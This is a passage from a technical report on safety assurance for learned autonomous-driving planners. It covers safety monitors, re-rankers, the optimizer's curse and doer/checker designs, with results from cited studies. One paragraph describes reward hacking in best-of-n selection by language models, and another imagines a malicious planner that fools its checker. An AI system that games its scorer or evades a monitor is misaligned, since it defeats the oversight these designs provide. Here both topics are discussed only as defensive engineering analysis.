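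Hard scenes don't undermine the resulting limit, because the proof already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. A channel is imperfect if it would fail on at least one demand. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible.

The evidence has to be strong, and could include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a single failure. One failure in final testing defeats the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the channel must then be replaced entirely. An assessor may also be unsure about the two numbers, for which Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95% confident in one limit and 90% confident in the other, the confidence in their product is at least 85%.

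A learned classifier rarely qualifies. Nobody can write a complete formal specification of an unsafe trajectory in terms of camera pixels, so the classifier can't be proved correct against one. Testing also usually shows that it is imperfect. If a filter misses 10% of unsafe picks, its probability of imperfection is 1. The limit is then the planner's own failure rate plus the allowance for common faults, which gives the filter no credit. The argument does not account for how often an imperfect channel works, even though a learned filter's value depends mainly on that.

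Some rule-based checks come closer to "perfection", a term Littlewood and Rushby apply to the whole design and implementation of a channel. An engineer might plausibly prove the correctness of a rule that rejects trajectories with impossible steering angles, because it needs only the trajectory and a few facts about the car. For a rule about the gap to other vehicles, the claim would also have to cover the object detector, which is usually a learned component.

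### A better controller and a less safe car

Even a simple monitor with its own sensor can depend on the component it checks. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The controller was a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. The monitor contained no machine learning. It used lidar, which the controller didn't use, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and it braked if the car was about to hit something.

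The experiment tested five versions of the controller, saved at different points during training, on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each trip ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. The recorded trip was then replayed with the monitor on. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so it could prevent a crash but never cause one.

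The main measure was monitor coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. Unlike a classifier's sensitivity, coverage counts an alarm as a success only if the car stops in time.

The fifth controller was the safest of the five on its own, and the second was generally the next safest. In default traffic, with 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, coverage was 0.76 with the second controller but only 0.57 with the fifth.

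| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, second → fifth controller | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

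With twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second when each ran alone, but 18% more often when each ran with the monitor. Its crash rate with the monitor was also higher than the second's in the other three rows.

The figures for default traffic show how this can happen. Over 100 km, the second controller would crash 50 times on its own, and the monitor would prevent 38 of these, leaving 12. The fifth controller would crash only 29 times, but the monitor would prevent about 17, leaving 12 or 13. Further training removed about 21 crashes, but the monitor prevented about 21 fewer, because the controller had mostly learned to avoid the kinds of crash that the monitor could already handle.

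An engineer who kept the old coverage figure would have underestimated the crash rate. Terrosi and colleagues multiplied the fifth controller's own crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor had missed with the second controller. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, this predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the observed rate of 0.174. The false-alarm rate doubled between the first and fifth controllers in the two settings with extra vehicles but hardly changed in the others.

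Coverage sometimes stays the same or rises when the controller improves. Between the first controller and the second, crashes in default traffic fell by almost half while coverage stayed at 0.76. Between the third and the fourth, the controller improved and coverage rose slightly. The engineer could not have predicted from the controller's own crash rate whether coverage would rise, fall or stay the same.

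Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers as proof that the effect exists, and say that the experiment doesn't show whether it is common or rare in real vehicles. The simulated car was crude, and even the best controller crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic. The five controllers were also successive stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a repeated training run would end the same way.

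The size of the effect is uncertain as well. Each traffic setting had 600 trips with at most one crash per trip, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. The 4% rise in default traffic could easily be due to chance. The drop in coverage is much less likely to be due to chance because it was large in all four settings.

Theory had already suggested that something like this could happen. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that debugging the versions in a redundant system makes each one more reliable but may also make them less diverse. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using the monitor's alarms to train the controller would reduce coverage further. It might, since the controller would learn most from the crashes the monitor can already detect.

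### A scorer that suits only one pool

Results from 2026 suggest that re-rankers can have a similar problem. Rao and colleagues trained one scorer on their planner's initial proposals and another on the trajectories from the correction stage, then used each scorer to select from both pools.

| Average PDMS of the chosen trajectory | Initial proposals | Corrected trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on initial proposals | 94.42 | 93.53 |
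| Scorer trained on corrected trajectories | 93.86 | 94.72 |

Each scorer was better at choosing from the pool it had trained on than the other scorer was. The second scorer did worse on the initial proposals even though it had the video features and the first did not.

The first row is more worrying for a developer who wants to upgrade the planner but keep the old re-ranker. In a separate check on 128 scenes, correction raised the average score of all the candidates from 75.16 to 81.05. But the trajectories that the first scorer chose from the corrected pool were worse on average than those it chose from the original pool. The car therefore drove slightly worse with better candidates, as in some of Terrosi and colleagues' tests.

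The differences range from about half a point to just over one point on a 100-point scale, and Rao and colleagues trained each configuration only once. A lower PDMS also doesn't necessarily mean more collisions.

### Reassessing the pair after retraining

The rate of unsafe picks that get past a filter is a sum over kinds of scene:

missed unsafe picks = sum of (share of scenes × planner's failure chance × filter's miss rate)

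Retraining the planner changes the middle factor, and retraining the filter changes the last one. The sum depends on whether the high values of both factors occur in the same scenes, so it can't be calculated from the two components' averages. The safety case should therefore require reassessing the planner and filter together after a change to either.

An invented example shows why a better average isn't enough. Retraining makes the planner ten times better in easy scenes but slightly worse in hard ones, while the filter from the cyclist example stays the same.

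| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's failure chance in hard scenes | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Planner's failure chance in easy scenes | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Planner's failure rate overall | 0.00020 | 0.00013 |
| Filter's sensitivity on the planner's unsafe picks | 95% | 91% |
| Missed unsafe picks | 0.000010 | 0.000012 |

After retraining, the planner on its own fails 35% less often, but 20% more unsafe picks get past the filter. The filter would have caught nearly all the failures that retraining removed.

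How much work the reassessment takes depends on what changed:

- If only the filter changed, the unsafe picks on file still come from the current planner. The engineer can run the new filter on them in an afternoon, provided nobody used them to train or tune it.
- If only the planner changed, the old unsafe picks show the mistakes of a planner that is no longer in the car. The scenes are reusable, but the engineer has to run the new planner in them and label its picks.
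- If a shared backbone changed, both components changed.
- If the system uses a re-ranker, any change to how the generator fills the pool counts as a change to the generator. This includes a change in the number of candidates.

After retraining the planner, the engineer needs to test it on a fresh sample of scenes, in the proportions that the car will meet, as well as on the scenes where the old planner failed. The new planner will almost certainly look better on the old failures, because those scenes were chosen for the old planner's mistakes, and any new failures will be in other scenes. By the same formula, moving the car to a different city also requires a reassessment, since the shares of scenes change even if both components stay the same.

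The safety case's claim about the filter should therefore name the versions of both components, as in "Filter version 3 rejects at least 90% of the unsafe picks made by planner version 7".

Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the whole architecture after every change takes much more work than assessing the parts separately. Showing a sensitivity of 99% would take another 3 million decisions for each new version of the planner. A developer who retrains the planner every week will probably have to release it less often or make a weaker claim about the filter.

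## Allowing for selection bias when ranking many candidates

A re-ranker's own scores can understate the risk of the trajectories it selects, which makes them misleading evidence for the safety case even though the car computes one for every trajectory it drives. Suppose the scorer predicts each candidate's chance of a collision. In one scene, all 64 candidates have a true chance of 1%, and the predictions are spread evenly between 0.2% and 1.8%, so they are right on average. The re-ranker picks the candidate with the lowest prediction, which is usually a little over 0.2%. Over many such scenes, the average predicted risk of the trajectories the car drove is about 0.2%, but the car collides in about 1% of them, more than four times as often as predicted.

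Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest unadjusted value estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero.

### How far the winner's score overstates its quality

The proof is short. Take a pool of candidates with fixed true qualities, and let v be the quality of the best one.

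- The winner's true quality is at most v.
- The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the best candidate, which averages v.

On average, then, the winner's score is at least v and its quality is at most v. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and whether or not the errors are independent.

The size of the gap depends on how different the candidates are. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are equally good, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and if they are 3 apart, it is 0.07. In the scene with the delivery van, 14 candidates creep round the van in nearly the same way. The choice among those 14 hardly matters, but the winner's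 score would be well above its quality, which does harm when somebody quotes the score as evidence.

For many candidates the calculation is easiest with normal distributions. Let each candidate's quality have mean 0 and standard deviation σ<sub>Q</sub>, and let the scorer add an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ<sub>E</sub>. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ<sub>Q</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>²). Write m<sub>n</sub> for the average of the largest of n independent standard normal values, which is about 2.34 for n = 64. The winner's average score is

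m<sub>n</sub> × √(σ<sub>Q</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>²)

With normal distributions, a candidate's expected quality is a fixed fraction of its score:

w = σ<sub>Q</sub>² / (σ<sub>Q</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>²)

The winner's average quality is therefore w times its average score, and the rest of the score is error. If quality and error have equal variances, w is one half. The winner of 64 candidates then scores 3.3 standard deviations of quality above the average candidate, and half of that lead is error.

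| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy replaces each candidate's raw score with its expected quality given that score. In this model, that means multiplying the score's difference from the average by w and adding the result to the average. The winner's quality then matches its adjusted score on average. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, raises the question of where the probability distributions come from. For a planner, engineers can reasonably estimate them by simulating the candidates in logged pools and comparing predicted with simulated scores.

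If every candidate's score is equally noisy, multiplying all the scores by the same factor w leaves their order unchanged. The correction makes the safety case more accurate, but the car still drives the same trajectory.

Developers run into the same effect when they choose a re-ranker. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions, and each version's benchmark score has a random error of 0.2 points. The version with the highest score will appear about 0.37 points better than it is. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in online experiments, where the estimated effects of the product changes that companies select for launch are often too large and have invalid confidence intervals. Developers can avoid the problem by testing the chosen version on scenes they didn't use to choose it.

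### When more candidates make the result worse

In the table, the winner's true quality rises as the pool grows, and this holds even for a much worse scorer. If the error variance is nine times the quality variance, the winner of 64 candidates is still 0.74 standard deviations better than average, and a larger pool would improve it further. The optimizer's curse alone is therefore no reason to keep the pool small. If the true quality of the chosen trajectories falls when engineers enlarge the pool, the scorer's errors must have some other structure.

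One possibility is that the scorer occasionally makes an enormous mistake. Suppose quality is normally distributed as before and the scorer is perfect, except that it adds 10 to the score of one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a candidate, which then ranks first. The chosen candidate's average quality rises from 1.4 with 8 candidates to 2.2 with 64 and 2.3 with 128, then falls to 2.2 with 256 and about 1.35 with 1,024.

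An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. If the classifier's scoring errors are heavy-tailed and there are enough candidates, the highest score mostly reflects the largest error, and the top-ranked candidate may be hardly better than a random choice.

The scorer may instead make larger errors on unfamiliar candidates. Suppose a familiar trajectory scores 3 and an unfamiliar one scores 4. For the familiar trajectory, the error variance equals the quality variance, so w is one half and the expected quality is 1.5. For the unfamiliar one, the error variance is four times the quality variance, so w is one fifth and the expected quality is 0.8. The re-ranker picks the unfamiliar trajectory because it has the higher score, even though its expected quality is lower. The Bayesian correction would reverse the order, but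 only if the engineer knows which candidates are unfamiliar and how much to distrust their scores.

Much of the theory comes from language models. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers and a reward model, which is a learned scorer, picks one. Researchers call it reward hacking when stronger selection raises the reward model's score but lowers the true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, true quality can behave in four ways as selection gets stronger:

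- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

Each pattern has at most one turning point, so searching for the best setting is practical. The search still requires answers whose true quality is known, because the reward model's score rises in every case.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, to work out when best-of-n selection keeps improving and when it suffers reward hacking. It cites a 2024 argument that reward-model errors dominate among the highest-scoring answers, especially when those errors are heavy-tailed.

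*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes the other explanation, that unfamiliar answers cause the trouble. It found that accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased under ordinary best-of-n selection. Its remedy is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty about each answer, subtract that from the answer's score, and choose the answer with the highest result.

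The engineer would test the two explanations differently on the planner. To test for heavy tails, the engineer would count how many of the highest-scoring candidates in many logged pools fail in simulation. To test for unfamiliarity, the engineer would compare the scorer's errors on the planner's ordinary proposals with its errors on the candidates the developers want to add to the pool.

### What happened when DriveTTO enlarged the pool

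Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment for driving in *DriveTTO*. For each of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, they took the 64 highest-ranked proposals from each of six planners and added 960 candidates to each pool, made by shifting endpoints, bending paths, and changing timing and controls. The scorer from DrivoR, one of the planners, chose a trajectory from each pool before and after the expansion.

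For every planner, the oracle score, which is the true score of the best candidate in the pool, rose, but the score of the trajectory that DrivoR's scorer chose fell.

| Planner, largest drop first | Change with one scorer | Change in oracle score | Advantage of two scorers over one in the larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | −1.89 | +0.22 | +2.18 |
| iPad | −1.88 | +0.36 | +2.34 |
| Hydra-MDP | −1.75 | +0.49 | +1.85 |
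| GTRS | −1.50 | +0.50 | +1.45 |
| ZTRS | −1.49 | +1.47 | +1.77 |
| RAP-DINO | −1.49 | +0.45 | +2.25 |

The simple normal model can't produce this result. The scorer was quite useful on the planners' own proposals. In a separate comparison on five of the planners, using it to choose among the original 64 proposals raised the average score by 0.26 to 3.43 PDMS points.

But the experiment is harsher than ordinary best-of-n selection. Of the 960 added candidates, 384 were random and 576 came from a search that repeatedly moved towards trajectories DrivoR's scorer rated highly. The search therefore favoured trajectories the scorer overrated as well as good ones, and the results do not show how much of the drop came from the number of candidates alone.

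The road itself may explain part of the drop. In one stopping scene, the high-scoring positions formed a strip 30 centimetres wide, and moving the requested endpoint by 5 centimetres changed the PDMS from 100 to 0. If a learned scorer makes a small error in locating such an edge, it will make a large error in scoring a candidate just beyond it, and small random changes to a good trajectory produce many such candidates.

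*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a different use of a scorer. For each moment before a human driver took over, the researchers built a pool of trajectories, used a scorer to choose better ones, and retrained the planner on those. The retrained planner completed 73.2% of 594 simulated scenarios when the pool held no randomly altered copies of the planner's 32 trajectories, 81.5% with three copies of each, and 78.6% with five. The drop from three copies to five is only 17 scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than the results from the six planners.

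### The full method and the failures it introduced

DriveTTO improves a plan while the car is driving, without retraining. It starts from the trajectory originally chosen by the ChainFlow planner and searches for better endpoints near existing proposals. It then adjusts the path and its timing, and develops two versions of the result, one by moving towards other proposals and the other by making small changes to acceleration and turning. Finally, it tries blends of the two. In these later steps, a new trajectory replaces the current one only if the scorers of both ChainFlow and DrivoR predict an improvement. The earlier steps rely on one scorer at a time.

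The average PDMS rose from 94.88 to 95.51. For a safety case, the zero scores are more informative than the average, since each one means the car left the drivable area or caused a collision. ChainFlow's own picks scored zero in 198 scenes. On average over three runs, DriveTTO eliminated about 102 of these zeros and introduced 41 new ones, so the share of scenes with a zero fell from 1.63% to 1.13%.

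| Method | Average PDMS | Zeros recovered | New zeros | Zeros remaining | Scenes that lost over 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pick | 94.88 | 0 | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| DriveTTO | 95.51 | 101.7 | 41.0 | 137.3 | 118 |
| DriveTTO with an early check against the original pick | 95.39 | 51.7 | 16.3 | 162.7 | 52 |
| DriveTTO with a final check against the original pick | 95.06 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 190.7 | 21 |
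| Simple search over acceleration and turning | 95.10 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 182.7 | 11 |

A developer would naturally report that failures fell by about 30%. An assessor should also ask about the 41 new zeros, because the old evidence recorded those scenes as safe. In the 118 scenes with large losses, the original picks averaged 92 points and DriveTTO's averaged 41. (A paired test of recovered against new failures can show whether a net gain like this one could be chance.)

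Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they used evaluation scenes to choose the configurations, which may have inflated the gains in the way Mudd and colleagues describe, and that the published confidence intervals don't allow for this. They say the gains need confirmation on independent recordings.

DriveTTO was also tested on Navhard, a harder set of scenes whose extended score (EPDMS) adds checks such as traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans. It scored 57.1 on the whole set, against a published 54.6 for DrivoR. On a subset of eight pairs, each made up of original scenes and their continuations, it scored 57.9, but DrivoR's original picks scored 61.6. Eight pairs are too few to show that the method does harm, but a company whose cars mostly meet scenes like those could not rely on the overall average.

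Speed is a further obstacle. DriveTTO takes a median of 1.31 seconds for encoding and search, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres. Rao and colleagues also used an interactive simulator, but it pauses until each plan is ready, so nobody has yet tested the method under real deadlines.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of candidates. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of their planner with 32, 64 and 96 proposals, which scored 93.9, 94.5 and 94.4, and kept 64. A developer who sets a cap this way needs labelled scenes and has to count collisions separately, because the cap with the best average score may not give the fewest collisions.

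A cap on the number of candidates removes some good trajectories. Three of the planners in the DriveTTO experiments choose from a list of 16,384 trajectories, and cutting that list to the top 64 lowered the oracle score by 3.2 to 6.0 points. A cap also lowers the worst-case limit np on the failure rate, and an assessor can read n from the configuration file. But at n = 64 that limit is still far too high for the running example, so the cap alone isn't enough to support the old claim.

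A second scorer helped more in DriveTTO's experiments. When both scorers had to approve a replacement and replacements were ranked by the smaller of the two predicted gains, the chosen trajectories were 1.45 to 2.34 points better than with one scorer. Even with two scorers, enlarging the pool beyond the original 64 trajectories improved the results by at most 0.36 points for five planners and worsened them by 0.17 points for GTRS.

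Adding a second scorer takes more computing time and introduces another learned component to assess. The benefit depends on whether the two scorers make different mistakes. In the normal model with 64 candidates and equal variances, averaging two scorers with independent errors raises the winner's true quality from 1.66 to 1.91. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 1.70. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that both scorers can favour the same harmful change. The safety case would therefore need the joint-failure tests for the two scorers as well as for the planner and the re-ranker.

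Another option is to lower each candidate's score according to its distance from the original pick, so that a distant candidate needs a much better score to win. ToAD, an earlier method that Rao and colleagues reproduced for comparison, penalises distance from the original plan during its search and compares the final candidate with that plan. It improved all six planners on the ordinary test scenes, by 0.18 to 1.62 points. But re-ranking the original 64 proposals did better for four of the five planners with comparable figures. ToAD differs from re-ranking in other ways, so the penalty may not be why it did worse.

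CLOVER uses a related penalty to stop the car changing plans. The penalty's reference is the single trajectory produced by a separate planner. Adding the penalty raised CLOVER's score for consistency between successive plans from 35.0 to 75.5, and its overall EPDMS from 89.3 to 90.4. These results are good evidence for using such a penalty against switching, but they provide little evidence about its effect on collisions.

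If the score is bounded, a penalty also guarantees a limit on how far the winning candidate can be from the original pick. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 2 per metre of average distance, no candidate that averages more than half a metre from the original pick can win. An assessor can verify this limit from the code. But half a metre is ten times the shift that turned a perfect trajectory into a failing one in the stopping scene. If the score has no upper limit, a large enough error outweighs any fixed penalty per metre, so heavy-tailed errors remain a problem.

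### Conservative training in CLOVER

CLOVER is meant to improve the pool so that the scorer has fewer bad candidates to misjudge. If the planner is simply trained to produce whatever the scorer scores highly, it learns the scorer's mistakes. When Ang and colleagues updated the planner and scorer together instead of alternating between them, the PDMS fell below 10.

The working method has two stages. The first trains the planner to cover the human driver's path and up to eight good alternatives per scene. The second alternates between training the scorer and training the planner. The scorer learns from the scores that the benchmark's rule-based evaluator gives the planner's current proposals. In the planner's step, a frozen copy of the planner makes proposals, the scorer selects the promising ones, and the planner learns to produce trajectories near them. An extra term in the training objective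 discourages the planner from moving far from the frozen copy.

| Measured over 64 proposals per scene | Baseline | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS of the chosen trajectory | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Oracle score | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Average score of all proposals | 79.7 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| Proposals scoring below 50 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Ang and colleagues prove a condition under which the second stage improves the pool. Let p be the share of proposals that are good and q the share of good ones among the scorer's selections. If the planner moves a fraction α of the way towards the selections, with a deviation of at most η, the new share of good proposals is at least

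p + α(q − p) − η

The scorer can be wrong about many trajectories, as long as its selections contain a larger share of good ones than the pool does. For example, if p is 0.35, q is 0.70, α is 0.1 and η is 0.01, the share of good trajectories rises to at least 0.375.

The CLOVER paper checks the condition by counting perfect scores over 12,146 scenes. It found that 35.4% of all proposals were perfect, compared with 69.7% of those the scorer rated at least 0.95 out of 1. This difference could be misleading because it pools all the scenes, while the theorem applies to each scene separately. A scorer that only recognised easy scenes, where most proposals are perfect anyway, could produce the same gap without being able to rank proposals within a scene. CLOVER's scorer evidently does more than recognise easy scenes, since it ranked a good trajectory (at least 0.95) above a bad one (at most 0.50)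 94.7% of the time. An assessor would still want the two percentages compared scene by scene, particularly in difficult scenes.

The biggest drawback of this remedy for the safety case is that it retrains the planner, so the old collision figures no longer apply. The theorem also does not cover which proposal the re-ranker chooses, so the chosen trajectories still need testing even if the pool has fewer bad candidates.

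### Replacing the original pick only above a margin

The remaining remedy is to keep the original pick unless another candidate's score exceeds the original's by a fixed margin. In the normal model, the margin only lowers quality, because a candidate with a higher score is better on average, however small the difference. A margin helps when the other candidates' scores have larger errors than the original pick's, as the enlarged pools suggest they do.

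Some direct evidence supports requiring a minimum score margin before replacing an output. Ren and colleagues replaced a recorded trajectory in their training data only if the best candidate scored more than 0.1 higher, and only within the six seconds before a takeover. This replaced 34% of the trajectories in that window, and the retrained planner completed 81.4% of scenarios. When they dropped both restrictions, the replacement rate rose to 78% and the completion rate fell to 79.4%. The difference in completion is only 12 scenarios out of 591, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the time window.

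DriveTTO's checks show why the comparison has to be with the original pick. In the full method, each accepted trajectory becomes the reference for the next comparison, so an early mistake can carry through to the final output. Requiring both scorers to approve the first blended trajectory against the original pick cut the number of large losses from 118 to 52. Applying the same test to the final output cut it to 21.

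This is the remedy that gives an assessor a claim to check, because it limits how often the car departs from the behaviour the old evidence covers. Suppose the margin is high enough that the re-ranker keeps every original pick in 99,500 of the 100,000 logged passes. If the re-ranker adds no delay, only the other 500 passes need a new simulation, and the 100,000 outcomes together fully test the new system. The old claim of fewer than 1 collision in 10,000 passes then holds with the same 95% confidence if there are at most 4 collisions, but not if there are 5 or more.

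An ordinary re-ranker would require a new simulation for nearly every pass, because on the enlarged pools even the rule that required both scorers' approval replaced the original pick in at least 99% of scenes for every planner.

The claim in the safety case could read: "The re-ranker changes the original pick in at most 0.5% of passes, and the passes it changes contain no more collisions than before." An assessor can check the first half from logs without labelling any trajectories, and the second half from 500 simulations. The engineers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because trying 20 margins and reporting the one with the fewest collisions would reintroduce the optimizer's curse.

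The drawback is that the re-ranker can rarely help. A pass contains about 100 plans, so changing 0.5% of passes may mean changing only 1 plan in 20,000. DriveTTO's final check required both scorers to predict a gain but set no further margin, and even this reduced the recovered failures from 102 to 11.

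## Choosing the checks, their order and the fallback

Requiring a score margin makes a re-ranker override the planner's choice less often, but the re-ranker can still select a bad trajectory that scores far above the rest. Engineers can add a check that blocks such a trajectory whatever its score. They must also decide what kind of check to use, where to put it, and what the car should do after a rejection.

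### Rules or another learned classifier

A rule-based check tests a trajectory against limits that engineers specified, whereas a learned classifier assesses it using patterns learned from labelled examples.

| | Rule-based check | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers can verify | That the code applies the rule correctly to its inputs | Error rates on a sample of outputs |
| Hazards it covers | Those that somebody wrote a rule for | Those that resemble its training examples |
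| Dependence on perception | Usually needs a list of objects and a map from other components | Extracts its own features or shares the planner's |
| Interruptions | Depend on margins that engineers can read and change | Depend on a score threshold, often with no clear reason for a particular rejection |

Rules are easier to verify but, like Aurora's invariants, they still depend on perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In the paper's simplified example, the safety checks are simple enough to treat as working exactly as specified, and the main uncertainty is in the neural networks that track other vehicles and supply their positions to the checks.

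A learned classifier can cover hazards that are hard to put into rules, such as a pedestrian who seems about to step into the road.

Neither learned checks nor verified rules reliably interrupt the system less than the other. Wang and colleagues' learned output check flagged more than half of collision-free cases. In a small simulation described below, a verified lidar rule kept the car from finishing its route in nine runs out of ten because of an obstacle in the next lane.

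Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. In their example, three checks based on radar, camera and lidar each request an emergency stop when an object comes too close, and the car brakes only if at least two agree. If each check has the illustrative sensitivity of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, voting raises the sensitivity to 97.2% and cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.03%. With the same fallback, the car would collide about 31 times less often than with the planner alone, compared with 5 times less often for a single check.

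Under the same assumption, voting also reduces the testing needed. If the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, Werling and colleagues estimate a chance of about 1 in 90,000 that at least two miss the same pedestrian. Reaching a similar estimate by testing the whole voting system would take about 100,000 successful stops. But radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object, because their algorithms sometimes fail to separate it from the background. An assessor should therefore ask for data on joint failures before accepting either calculation.

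### Doer/checker and Simplex

In a doer/checker design, a complex component (the doer) proposes actions, and a simpler one (the checker) approves or blocks them. Developers put their most rigorous work into the checker so that the safety case can rely less on the doer.

Koopman, Kane and Black suggest testing whether a design achieves this by imagining that the doer knows every detail of the design and tries to cause the worst possible harm. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-relevant and needs rigorous development too.

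If the checker in the running example got its list of nearby cars from the planner, a malicious planner could leave the oncoming car off the list and pull out. The checker therefore needs its own list. A learned re-ranker is also vulnerable to a malicious planner, which could fill the pool with dangerous trajectories that the scorer overrates. Real planners aren't malicious, but DriveTTO's search for high-scoring trajectories also found some that the scorer overrated.

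The Simplex architecture adds a second controller that can take over. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the parts as they apply to a car:

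- The advanced controller aims at comfort and progress as well as safety. It may use machine learning, and its complexity makes its safety hard to verify.
- The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. It might follow a fixed rule that is guaranteed to be safe in certain situations.
- The decision module switches between them according to the state of the car and its surroundings.

The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still keep the car safe. Behind the delivery van, a baseline controller that brakes in lane works well until the car pulls out. Once the car is halfway into the opposite lane with another car close ahead, braking may no longer prevent a crash. The module therefore has to reject the pull-out before it begins, and a check that only measures the current gap would act too late. (Aircraft standards cover similar designs under the name runtime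 assurance.)

A checker that stops the car too often creates pressure to let the planner override it. A faulty planner could then override it too, which would remove the benefit of having the checker.

### Rules before ranking, after ranking, or both

Suppose a rule rejects any trajectory that comes within 30 centimetres of another vehicle. Of the 64 candidates behind the van, the 6 that pull out fail. The re-ranker ranks one of these 6 first and a trajectory that waits and then creeps round the van second.

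- If the rule comes before ranking, it removes the 6 pull-outs, and the re-ranker picks the creeping trajectory from the other 58.
- If the rule comes after ranking and a rejection triggers the fallback, the car stops.
- If the rule comes after ranking and a rejection leads to the next candidate, the system works down the list until it reaches the creeping trajectory.

If each candidate's score stays fixed, the first and last arrangements always choose the same trajectory, the highest-scoring one that passes. They differ mainly in computing time, because filtering first means checking all 64 candidates. Going straight to the fallback never lets through an unsafe candidate that filtering first would block, but it causes more stops.

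The check's position matters more when something changes the trajectory after ranking. Suppose the creeping trajectory clears the van by 40 centimetres, and a later component smooths the path and cuts the gap to 20. Every candidate given to the re-ranker had passed the rule, but the car drives a path that breaks it. Applying the rule again after smoothing catches this. A claim about every emitted trajectory therefore needs a check on the final output, including any fallback trajectory. Checking before ranking still helps because the final check then has fewer trajectories to reject.

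Even a final check supports only a claim about its own inputs. If the detector misses the oncoming car, the pull-outs still keep their distance from every vehicle on the object list, so they pass the rule in either position. The check therefore supports only the claim that the planned path stays at least 30 centimetres from the predicted position of every detected vehicle. The safety case needs separate evidence about missed vehicles, wrong predictions and how closely the car follows its plan.

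*DiffVLA++* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies two more selection steps after an early filter. The system starts with a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories and discards those that leave the drivable area, which a separate network predicts from the front camera. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of six predicted scores, including collisions, road boundaries and progress. It then compares the top-ranked trajectory with one from a vision-language-action model (a language model adapted to read camera images and output a path) and chooses the one with the higher score.

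The paper does not mention applying the filter to the language model's path. The planner also adds a learned offset to each listed trajectory, and it is unclear from the description whether the filter tests the trajectory before or after this step. An assessor would have to settle both points before accepting any claim about the output.

On the two stages of a public benchmark, DiffVLA++ scored 98.6 and 95.3 out of 100 for staying in the drivable area. Its final trajectories sometimes left that area despite the filter, perhaps because the predicted drivable area was wrong or because some trajectories bypassed the filter. Gao and colleagues report no run without the filter, so the filter's benefit is unknown.

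### From SafetyNet to the hybrid planners of 2026

*SafetyNet* is an early example of a rule-based check on a learned planner that drove on public roads. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained the planner on 300 hours of human driving. It produced one trajectory at a time, and a fallback layer tested it in three ways:

- Could the car physically follow it, within limits on acceleration, curvature and steering?
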